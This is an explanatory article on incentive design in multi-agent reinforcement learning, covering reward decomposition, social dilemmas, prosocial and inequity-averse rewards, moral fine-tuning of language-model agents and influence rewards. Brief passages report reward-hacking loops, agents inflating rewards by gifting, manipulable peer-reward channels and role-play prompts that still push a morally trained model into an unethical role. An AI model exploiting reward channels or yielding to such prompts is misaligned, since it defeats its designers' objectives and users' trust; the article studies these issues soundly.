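# Incentive design in multi-agent reinforcement learning with intrinsic and peer-provided rewards

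## How an agent's total reward is put together

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, its reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where each agent's actions affect the others' rewards. The agents' interests often partly conflict, because each gains by taking too much of a shared resource or leaving the work to someone else, but all of them lose when everyone does so. Incentive design is meant to prevent that outcome by changing the rewards the agents learn from.

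A designer can build the extra reward into an agent, for example as a penalty for earning more reward than its neighbours. Agents can also reward one another as they see fit, exchange rewards under a fixed protocol, or bind themselves by contract. Who controls each part of the reward determines whether these arrangements still work when an agent lies or acts only in its own interest.

### Learning in a shared environment

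The usual model is the Markov game. At each step, each agent sees all or part of the environment's state and picks an action. The state and the agents' actions together determine, with some randomness, the next state and a separate reward for each agent. A policy is a rule that turns what an agent sees into probabilities over its actions. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one full play of the game. Later rewards usually count a little less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

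Many of the agents in this field learn by policy gradient. The policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and after an episode the algorithm changes the probability of each action the agent took in proportion to the return that followed it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t), \qquad G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

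Here π is the policy, o the observation, a the action, r the reward and β the size of the learning step. Practical versions subtract a baseline from G, so that an action becomes more likely only if it turned out better than expected. Rewards affect the update only through G, so a reward for eating an apple and a reward of the same size from a neighbour have the same effect on learning. Every scheme for rewarding other agents relies on this.

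An independent learner runs such an update on its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call this a kind of bounded rationality, because no agent reasons about how the others learn and each experiences their learning only as continual change in the environment. The assumption keeps large experiments tractable, but an independent learner can't recognize that its own defection teaches the others to defect later.

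### Four terms, and who controls them

The total reward of agent j at one step is

$$r_j^{\text{total}} = r_j^{\text{env}} + r_j^{\text{int}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r_{i \to j} - c_j$$

Agent j's total reward consists of the environment reward, which comes from the task; the intrinsic reward, which j computes internally; the incentives that other agents send to j; and the charge c for the incentives j sends. An agent that sends an incentive is a reward-giver, and the agent that learns from it is the recipient. Peer incentivization is any scheme in which learning agents reward or penalise one another.

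| Part | Who computes it | Who pays | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | The task, by its designer's rules | Nobody | The designer; a faulty sensor; other agents, by acting on the task |
| Intrinsic reward | The agent itself | Nobody | Whoever builds the agent; other agents, if their reported rewards are an input |
| Incentives received | The reward-givers | The giver, a budget, or nobody | The giver; anyone with access to the channel; a recipient that ignores them |
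| Charge for giving | The rules of the scheme | The giver | Whoever sets the rules |

The scale of the environment reward in this table can change during training. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) lists noisy sensors, worn hardware, revised specifications and shifting market demand as possible reasons. Doubling every environment reward can leave the strategic problem unchanged, but an incentive chosen to suit the old rewards may no longer be the right size.

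The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common method of combining rewards, a weighted sum of the intrinsic reward and the environment's (extrinsic) reward. An agent computes its intrinsic reward internally, but that reward can still depend on other agents. Inequity aversion, for example, is an intrinsic penalty for earning more or less than others, so an agent needs to know what the others earn. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) let every agent observe a running average of every player's reward. If the players reported those figures themselves, a false report would change an honest agent's intrinsic reward.

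Whether an incentive is deducted from the giver's own reward is a design choice that changes the game. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) compares three rules in a setting where giving is an ordinary action. Under zero-sum gifting, the giver loses exactly what it sends, so the total reward stays the same. Under a fixed budget, each agent has a set amount per episode that it can give away but not keep, so giving doesn't reduce its own reward. Giving from a replenishable budget doesn't reduce the agent's reward either, but this budget grows with the environment reward the agent collects. Both budgets add new reward to the system.

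*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a learned incentive function, separate from its policy, that decides how much reward to give other agents. The cost of giving is deducted from the incentive function's objective rather than from the policy's reward, because the policy does not decide what to give. In the formula above, c is therefore zero, although giving still has a cost. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that nothing in such a set-up checks incoming incentives, so whatever number a sender transmits goes directly into the recipient's learning.

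### The Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The standard example has two players and two actions. The first number in each cell is the row player's environment reward.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

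Yang and colleagues, Nikkhoo and colleagues, and Altmann and colleagues all use these payoffs. They give a player two reasons to defect. One is greed, because a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 instead of −1. The other is fear, because a player who defects against a defector gets −2 instead of −3. In Chicken, the only reason to defect is greed, since mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In Stag Hunt, the only reason is fear, so a player who was sure its partner would cooperate would cooperate too. A scheme that removes greed but not fear turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, where mutual defection can still persist.

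Defecting raises the defector's reward by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. If an independent learner cooperates with probability p, its expected reward therefore falls at a constant rate of 1 as p rises, and the policy gradient points towards defection from every starting position. An agent that adds w times the other's reward to its own will cooperate once 2w exceeds 1, so w must be above one half. A peer-provided reward for cooperating must exceed 1 to change the recipient's choice. If the full amount is deducted from the giver's own reward, it must also stay below 2 for the giver to gain.

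In real conflicts, cooperating is rarely a single action. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma for games played over many steps, in which cooperating is a policy. To test whether a game qualifies, researchers choose some policies that count as cooperative and some that count as defecting, play them against each other, and record the returns in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if those returns satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma. However, the table leaves out a good deal about the game. Leibo and colleagues studied an apple-gathering game and a pack-hunting game that both reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet a change in the environment that favoured cooperation in one discouraged it in the other.

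Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to any number of players by comparing the average returns of a cooperator and a defector as the number of other cooperators varies. Fear then means that defectors get a higher average return than cooperators when few others cooperate, and greed means that they get a higher one when many others do.

### Four test environments

**Escape Room**, which Yang and colleagues introduced, has N agents and three places: a start, a lever and a door. An agent that goes through the door receives 10 and ends the episode, but the door opens only if M other agents pull the lever. An agent receives −1 for pulling the lever, and also for any move made while too few agents are at the lever. Staying put gives a reward of 0. The episode ends after five steps if no agent has gone through the door. The agents' highest possible combined reward is 9 when N = 2 and M =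 1, and 8 when N = 3 and M = 2.

**Cleanup** is a public goods problem on a grid. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick in a field, while a river some distance away fills with waste. Apple growth falls linearly to zero as the waste builds up. Each episode starts with slightly more waste than it takes to stop growth, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river can't pick apples. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, five agents can also punish each other with a beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Yang and colleagues used two agents on smaller maps and removed the beam.

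In **Harvest**, by contrast, agents cooperate by holding back. Apples are again worth 1, and they regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. In the settings of Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple if at least three others are within two squares, 0.5% if there is one, and 0% if there are none. A patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game and gave agents a beam that removes its target from play for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty to either side. In later versions, Hughes and colleagues replaced the removal with the fine used in Cleanup, while Altmann and colleagues kept the removal and charged each agent 0.01 per step.

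**The Coin game** has two players, red and blue, on a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. When both players ignore colour, half the coins they pick up trigger this penalty, so each coin adds 1 − ½ · 2 = 0 to the joint score on average. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library of such environments, gives the same expected reward. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) found that selfishly trained agents score close to this, averaging 2 points each per game, while a pair trained on the sum of both players' rewards averaged 68 each.

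### One lever and one door

Suppose the roles in the two-player Escape Room are fixed, so that one agent can pull the lever and the other can use the door. If the lever agent pulls, it gets −1 and the door agent gets 10. If it stays where it is, it gets 0. It does better by staying, so the door remains shut and the agents miss a joint gain of 9. Letting the agents choose their own roles does not help, because each would rather be at the door. When Yang and colleagues trained ordinary policy-gradient agents on the game, the agents either stayed at the start or went to the closed door, and the sum of their rewards was negative.

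If the lever agent also receives an intrinsic reward equal to w times the door agent's environment reward, pulling the lever is worth −1 + 10w to it, which is positive when w exceeds 0.1. (The threshold falls to one eleventh if the door agent would otherwise waste a move and lose 1.) A small w is enough here because the benefit to the door agent is ten times the cost to the lever agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit is only twice the cost, so the threshold is one half.

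Alternatively, the door agent gives the lever agent p for each pull, out of its own reward. The lever agent ends with p − 1 and the door agent with 10 − p, so any transfer between 1 and 10 leaves both better off than no escape. How they split the combined 9 depends on bargaining, and a self-interested door agent would prefer a transfer just above 1. If giving doesn't reduce the door agent's own reward, there is no upper limit, and it could send 50 without ending up worse off.

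Both remedies lead to the same behaviour but have different drawbacks. Under the intrinsic reward, the lever agent takes a real loss of 1 and gets nothing back from the door agent, so somebody must have been willing to build it that way. The payment requires no goodwill, but the door agent has to discover that paying works, and it can see this only after the lever agent has learned from the payment and changed its behaviour.

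### Shaping that leaves the game alone

Designers of single agents have long added rewards for a more modest purpose, which is to speed up learning. A robot that earns something only on reaching a distant goal may never stumble on it, so the designer adds small bonuses for progress. This can backfire. A learner that earns a bonus whenever its simulated bicycle moves towards the goal may find that riding in a loop collects the bonus for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that lack a particular form. In the safe form, potential-based shaping, the designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

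$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode these bonuses cancel in pairs, because the agent gives back on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions cannot change this total, so the best policy is the same with or without the bonuses. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may lead to a worse policy. Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for several common algorithms, a learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with different estimates of what each action is worth.

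The same cancellation holds when there are several agents. Each agent's return shifts by a constant, so its best reply to the others doesn't change and any social dilemma remains. If the lever agent gets a potential of 5 for being at the lever, it collects the bonus on arrival and loses it when the episode ends, so pulling is still worth −1. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the bonus cannot depend on the action because there is only one state.

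The added reward must therefore change the game to make an independent learner pull the lever. Both remedies above do this by changing which action is best, not just how quickly the agent finds it. The theorem's guarantee then no longer applies, so a badly chosen weight or payment can make the agents pursue something the designer never wanted, as the bicycle bonus did.

### What to count as success

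Once agents can create reward for one another, their total reward no longer shows how well they did the task. For example, the lever agent with w = 0.2 gets a total reward of −1 + 2 = 1 for pulling, and the door agent gets 10. Their totals add up to 11, although the task itself gave only 9. The problem is worse when agents can give reward without losing any of their own, because two agents can stand still, send each other 50, and both have a high total reward while the door stays locked.

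Success should therefore be measured by the collective return, which is the environment reward of all agents summed over an episode, excluding incentives. Published figures do not always exclude them. Lupu and Precup count gifts as part of an agent's return. Under zero-sum gifting, this does not change the average, because every gift has a matching loss. Under their fixed budget of 40 per agent per episode, however, gifts could raise the average return by up to 40 without the agents collecting any more apples. Lupu and Precup note that such gifts could draw agents away from the task.

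There is something to be said on the other side. If an incentive stands for money or some other thing of value, leaving it out misjudges who is well off. Equality is usually measured as

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

where R is an agent's return and N the number of agents; E is 1 when all earn the same. In the Escape Room, environment rewards of −1 and 10 give an equality of about 0.39. A payment of 5.5 leaves both agents with 4.5, and equality computed on total reward is then 1. Which figure is right depends on whether the payment can buy anything outside training, and in the experiments it is normally just a number in an update. The formula has a further limit, in that it presupposes a positive sum of returns. For a lone defector and a lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives 1.5, which means nothing.

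Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect positive rewards. In a Harvest episode of 1,000 steps, steady picking gives about 500, while a group that strips the field at an even pace in the first 200 steps scores about 100. Perolat and colleagues used it alongside collective return, equality and a measure they call peace, which tracks how many agents are in play rather than temporarily removed. Their results show why one measure is not enough. As their agents became skilled at picking apples, the harvest fell to less than half of what they had gathered while moving at random. The harvest later recovered to slightly above its original level, and sustainability also recovered. Peace kept falling because the agents had learned to shoot one another out of the game, and the smaller number left in play no longer exhausted the field.

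## Intrinsic rewards that make an agent care about others' outcomes

Perolat and colleagues trained agents that stopped exhausting the apple field only after learning to shoot one another out of play. Each agent's reward did not depend on how much the others ate. A designer who controls an agent can change that by adding a social preference, an intrinsic reward that depends on how the other agents are doing.

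Giving agents a preference about others' outcomes is a reasonable starting point. With the right preference, cooperating maximises the agent's own total reward, so no agent has to work out how much a cooperative act benefits its neighbour, offer a reward for it, or wait to see whether that reward had any effect. Agents can cooperate even with strangers they meet for a single round, who will have no chance to return the favour. The preference can also make learning easier. In Harvest, the harm from picking too fast appears much later, and a learner struggles to connect it with the apples it took, whereas a penalty for being ahead of the others arrives while the agent is still eating. A company that runs a whole fleet of robots can write the preference into all of them, so it doesn't have to rely on voluntary adoption.

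People appear to care about others' outcomes. In the Dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but most subjects give between 10% and 50%. Hughes and colleagues cite this finding as support for building similar preferences into learning agents.

### Adding the other agent's reward

The simplest social preference is the prosocial reward, which adds some of the other agent's reward to the agent's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, write it as a weighted average:

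$$U_i = (1-s)\,R_i + s\,R_j$$

An agent that weights its own reward by 1 − s and the other agent's by s is selfish at s = 0, counts both rewards equally at s = ½, and ignores its own at s = 1. For s < 1, dividing the weighted sum by 1 − s gives the agent's own reward plus w times the other's, where w = s/(1 − s).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation requires w to be above ½, s must therefore be above ⅓. With w = 1, the row player's total reward is:

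| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −2 | −3 |
| **Defect** | −3 | −4 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 in both columns, which removes both greed and fear. The policy gradient points towards cooperation from every starting position.

Peysakhovich and Lerer focused mainly on the Stag Hunt, with a designer who controls only one of the two agents. In their game, two agents that hunt together get 2 each, an agent that forages gets 1 whatever its partner does, and an agent that hunts alone suffers a loss. If that loss is 2, a selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least ¾ likely to hunt. For an agent with s = ½, the threshold falls to ⅜. They proved that raising s in either player widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. In their experiments with policy-gradient learners, making one agent prosocial worked almost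 as well as making both prosocial. A designer who cares only about their own agent's score could therefore still have a reason to make it prosocial.

The result weakens in larger groups. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the chance that everyone would hunt. But when every agent played with every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest contribution sets the payoff for the whole group, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

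### Aiming for a particular split

Psychologists describe people by their social value orientation, meaning how they prefer to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation* is one of several works to borrow the idea for reinforcement learning; in full, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes competitive people, who want to be as far ahead as possible, from prosocial people, who want the group to do well, and altruistic people, who want others to do well. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an intrinsic reward by measuring the split as an angle:

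$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\right|$$

Here r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other agents, and θ^SVO is the agent's target split. At 0° the agent receives everything, at 45° it receives as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others receive everything. The penalty grows as the actual split moves further from the target.

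This angle makes sense only when rewards are not negative. Adding 3 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition without changing the strategic problem. Mutual cooperation then gives 2 each, mutual defection gives 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. An agent with a target of 45° receives no penalty when the rewards are equal and a penalty of w·π/4 when they are unequal. If w exceeds 4/π (about 1.27), cooperating with a cooperator is better for the agent than exploiting it. Against a defector, however, the agent has even more reason to defect than a selfish agent has. With a target of 90° and w above the same threshold, cooperating is better whether the partner cooperates or defects. McKee and colleagues call the 45° agents prosocial, but the 45° target favors equal rewards even when they are low, unlike s = ½.

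McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, in random groups of five. Some populations had a single orientation and others had a mixture.

| Population | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −10 | 0.16 | 588 | 0.90 |
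| All 45° | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| All 90° | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |

The all-90° populations produced a lot but divided it very unevenly. The two-player Escape Room shows how this can happen. If each agent wants only the other to be rewarded, both go to the lever and nobody uses the door. Somebody has to accept the reward, and in the all-90° populations a few agents specialised in doing so while the rest worked. A mixed population largely avoids this problem because its members differ from the start. The comparison favours the 90° agents over the 45° agents, because McKee and colleagues chose w to maximise production in all-altruist populations.

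### Penalising inequality

Inequity aversion, a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, reduces an agent's reward both when it is behind the others and when it is ahead of them:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The weight α applies to being behind and can be thought of as envy. The weight β applies to being ahead and resembles guilt. (This β has nothing to do with the size of the learning step.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player's total reward becomes:

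| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −3 − 3α |
| **Defect** | −3β | −2 |

Greed disappears when β exceeds ⅓. Fear increases, because cooperating with a defector now yields 1 + 3α less than defecting, compared with 1 less in the original game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a Stag Hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is better only when

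$$p > \frac{1+3\alpha}{3\alpha+3\beta}$$

For two agents that begin by cooperating half the time, this requires β to be greater than α + ⅔. Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α is greater than β. Agents with such preferences would therefore end up in mutual defection from that starting point. This is consistent with the experiments of Altmann and colleagues, whose inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in this game with either the usual or rescaled payoffs.

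In a longer game, agents rarely get their rewards at the same moment, so comparing rewards step by step would make whoever had just eaten an apple look rich. Hughes and colleagues instead compared a running trace of each agent's rewards:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

The trace e replaces r inside the two penalties, and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. If γλ were 0.9, for example, an apple's contribution to the trace would start at 1 and fall to about 0.35 after ten steps. The penalty applies at every step while the gap lasts, so with β = 0.05 and the others earning nothing, one apple would bring its eater penalties totaling about 0.5. This helps explain how Hughes and colleagues could get their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, although 0.05 is far too small to remove greed from a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

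In their 2018 experiments with groups of five agents, Hughes and colleagues found that the two penalties helped in different games. In Cleanup, agents with a penalty for being ahead kept the river clean, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning. An agent could reduce its lead by cleaning, since that made more apples grow for the others. A penalty for being behind did not help. In Harvest, the penalty for being ahead brought only a small improvement, but a single agent with a penalty for being behind could protect the field by fining the agents that took too much. The fines used up a large part of the group's reward. When the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward, its benefit disappeared, which supports the view that it works by giving agents an early signal of later harm.

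### Estimating rewards that the agent can't see

All these preferences take the other agents' rewards as an input. In a simulation the designer can simply supply them. Outside one, cars from competing manufacturers have no reason to disclose their objectives. (A reward for influencing what others do avoids this problem, but influence can be harmful as well as helpful.)

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) let each agent estimate the others' rewards from its own experience. During training, an agent sees what the others observe and do, but not what reward they get. It learns a model that predicts its own reward from an observation, an action and the next observation, then applies that model to the other agents. An agent that has been rewarded for eating apples will estimate that a neighbour eating an apple has received a reward of 1. The estimates go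 into the same running trace and social preferences as before.

An agent that spends all its time cleaning could forget how much reward an apple gives, so it stores its own rewarded experiences and keeps training on them. The social preference is off for the first 20,000 steps while the reward model trains.

Mohamed and colleagues tried using the estimates in two ways. One version adds the social preference to the reward, as Hughes and colleagues did. The other leaves the reward alone and changes the policy update, so that an action becomes more likely if, by the agent's own estimates, the other agents then did better than expected.

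Some versions also have a look-ahead. A running trace makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. The look-ahead corrects this by adding an estimate of future reward:

$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + w_V\,\gamma\,V_i(o_j')$$

Here e_ij is agent i's estimate of j's trace, and V_i(o_j′) is the return i would expect if it were in j's new position. The factor w_V puts this value on the same scale as the trace.

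Mohamed and colleagues ran experiments in Escape Room, Cleanup and Harvest. For each learner, they chose the settings using three random seeds, then trained it from scratch on eight new seeds. They compared the results with those of selfish learners and of learners that received everyone's true rewards.

In Escape Room, with five agents and three needed at the lever, the maximum collective return is 17. Selfish learners got about zero. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead reached 17, as did the best agents with true rewards. Prosocial agents that used the estimates in the policy update averaged 15.7. At every group size tested from two to twelve, at least one version with estimated rewards reached the maximum, but with seven or more agents only two of the sixteen versions came within 10% of it. The general approach can therefore work across these group sizes, but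 a designer would need to tune it again for each one.

In Harvest, which was harder, seven selfish learners collected a total of 211, and prosocial agents that used estimated rewards in the policy update collected 416. Prosocial agents with true rewards collected 657, but one agent took about 560 of that. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward, with no information about the others, collected 302, so part of the improvement over selfish learning may not come from social preferences.

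### Who does the cleaning

Cleanup shows most clearly how a high collective return can hide an unfair division of work. These are the average results for five agents:

| Social preference | Source of others' rewards | Collective return | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 248 | 5 |
| Prosocial | True | 1,530 | 0 |
| Prosocial | Estimated, in the reward | 1,512 | 0 |
| Prosocial | Estimated, in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 |
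| Social value orientation | True | 1,405 | 5 |
| Social value orientation | Estimated, in the policy update | 1,205 | 84 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated, in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

In the most productive group in the table, the poorest agent got nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. A prosocial reward gives the agents little incentive to change this, because it rises with the others' total regardless of who earns it. In the inequity-averse group with estimated rewards, the poorest agent got 252 against an average of 271. The two poorest agents still did 51% of the cleaning, though an equal share would have been 40%.

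The inequity-averse agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, and adding it to the agents with estimated rewards doubled their collective return, so the comparison does not show that estimated rewards are better than true ones. Among prosocial agents, using estimated rewards led to the same division between eaters and cleaners as using true ones.

Escape Room has a different fairness problem, because in every episode someone has to lose 1 by pulling the lever. The agents can share that cost only by taking turns. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a record of how much everyone had earned in earlier episodes, and reduced the value of further gains to an agent that had been ahead. In one five-agent group, the poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, while the collective return fell from 17 to about 13. The agents had learned to share the cost but not to coordinate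 their turns. In a related five-agent run, each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time. Exactly three did so in only 18% of episodes, the rate expected if they chose independently.

Measures of fairness need the same caution as collective return, because an even division doesn't prove that the agents care about one another. In Harvest, the poorest agent received 31 under the selfish control that rescaled its own reward, more than under any of the learners with a social preference.

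### Limited views and different values

In the main experiments, every agent could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted the view to a 15-by-15 window and retuned the learners, the inequity-averse agents that had divided rewards most fairly in Cleanup collected nothing. Their reward estimates were still accurate, correlating at 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The look-ahead failed because an agent had to estimate the value of a neighbour's position from a window showing a different part of the map, so it could react to a gap that may not exist.

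Two further tests support this explanation. Without the look-ahead, the same agents collected 111. Agents with true rewards collected 573 without the look-ahead and nothing with it. Prosocial agents that used their estimates in the policy update still collected about 1,280. The look-ahead therefore made inequity aversion work with a full view but broke it with a partial view, which is a serious limitation for agents outside a simulation.

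Another test dropped the assumption that all agents have the same reward function. Two of the five agents in Cleanup received 2 for each apple and the other three received 1, so an agent's model of its own reward was no longer accurate for every other agent. The poorest agent was still better off in groups that used estimated rewards than in groups that used true rewards: 101 against 1 for prosocial agents, 224 against 117 for inequity-averse agents, and 121 against 16 for agents with a social value orientation.

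This does not show that misjudging others' values is harmless. The agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest in every group, including those where everyone could see the true rewards. Since no group acted on the difference, being unable to see it did no harm. All the agents in the test were also rewarded for the same events. If one agent earned its reward from apples and another from something the first had never experienced, the first agent's model of its own reward would be of little use for estimating the other's.

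### Selfish partners

A prosocial agent with w = 1 cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever its partner does, so against a selfish agent it gets an environment reward of −3 in every round while its partner gets 0. Their combined −3 is still better than the combined −4 from mutual defection, which benefits a designer responsible for both agents but not someone who owns only the prosocial one. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this risk of exploitation. Hughes and colleagues describe their agents with a penalty for being ahead as "quite exploitable", because these agents succeeded in Cleanup only when most of the group had the same preference.

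The objection doesn't apply where a single designer controls every agent, but relying on this reply limits the approach to such cases. Another option is to choose a preference that is harder to exploit. An inequity-averse agent that has learned to expect defection will defect too, so it gets −2 instead of −3. The fear that makes mutual defection stable therefore also protects the agent. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind also gives an agent a reason to fine those who take too much.

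An agent can also cooperate conditionally. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and had the agent use it only while its partner cooperated. Two agents could instead contract to exchange shares of their rewards, which would give each a stake in the other's success without requiring either to be generous. These arrangements protect the agent better than a built-in preference does, but they lack its main advantage, which is that it requires nothing from the other agent.

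### Moral rewards for language-model agents

The same approach can shape agents built on large language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on single-round social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, but with 3 added to every payoff. The models consistently defected.

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) fine-tunes a language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma using an intrinsic reward that explicitly encodes moral values. Developers usually train language models on people's preferences between possible answers, which leaves the underlying values implicit. The paper tests utilitarian rewards, which depend on consequences, and deontological rewards, which depend on whether an action follows a moral rule. A utilitarian reward equal to the players' combined payoff is the prosocial reward with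 w = 1. A deontological reward might penalise defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, whatever the result.

Tennant and colleagues found that this training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned anything general. *Pedagogical Games* offers better evidence. It fine-tuned a model on purely numerical games and found up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments, but only when the training used repeated public goods games of a difficulty suited to the model. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not carry over in this way, which is a reason to doubt that the Prisoner's Dilemma alone is enough.

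Moral training also has to withstand pressure from other agents and users. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that this training made a 27-billion-parameter model much more resistant to instructions to adopt an unethical role. However, one type of role-play still worked, and the model's accuracy on a test of ethical judgement fell by about 11 percentage points. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can make language models more cooperative but also easier for self-interested agents to exploit, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

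Tewolde and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that this kind of training helps only if those who deploy the models choose to use it. A company has less reason to do so if its competitors' agents will exploit its own. Even a cooperative model may not stay that way, because further training on its own payoff in single-round dilemmas would push it back towards defection.

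## Intrinsic rewards for influence and curiosity, and rewards that are learned or inferred

A social preference needs some measure of how well the other agents are doing. Rewards for influence or curiosity don't need this measure, because they depend on how much an agent changes the others' behaviour or how unfamiliar its situation is. A designer can also leave the form of the reward unspecified and let an algorithm search for one that works.

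### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for having a causal effect on what other agents do. Suppose agent k acts first and agent j sees k's action before choosing its own. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Take the probabilities with which j chooses its actions, given what k actually did.
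2. Work out what those probabilities would have been if k had done something else and nothing else had changed.
3. Average j's probabilities over all the actions k might have taken, weighting each by how likely k was to take it. The result describes how j would behave if it took no notice of k.
4. Measure how far the probabilities in step 1 are from this average.

$$r_k^{\text{inf}} = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\Big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\,p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j)\Big]$$

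The distance D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P·ln(P/Q) over j's actions, where P is a probability from step 1 and Q is the corresponding average. It is zero when the two distributions match. The agent trains on a weighted sum of this reward and its environment reward.

Suppose k moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and j cooperates 90% of the time after k cooperates and 10% of the time after k defects. If k is equally likely to do either, j cooperates 50% of the time on average. The influence reward for cooperating is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Defecting earns the same reward because it shifts j's probability of cooperating just as far in the other direction.

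If k already cooperates 80% of the time, j's average rises to 74%. Cooperating then earns k an influence reward of 0.08, while defecting earns 0.92, because the rarer action moves j further from its average. Against j, k's expected environment reward is −1.2 for cooperating and −1.8 for defecting, so even a selfish agent should cooperate. Adding the influence reward at full weight changes the totals to about −1.12 and −0.88, so the policy gradient pushes k towards defection, as it does at any weight above about 0.72.

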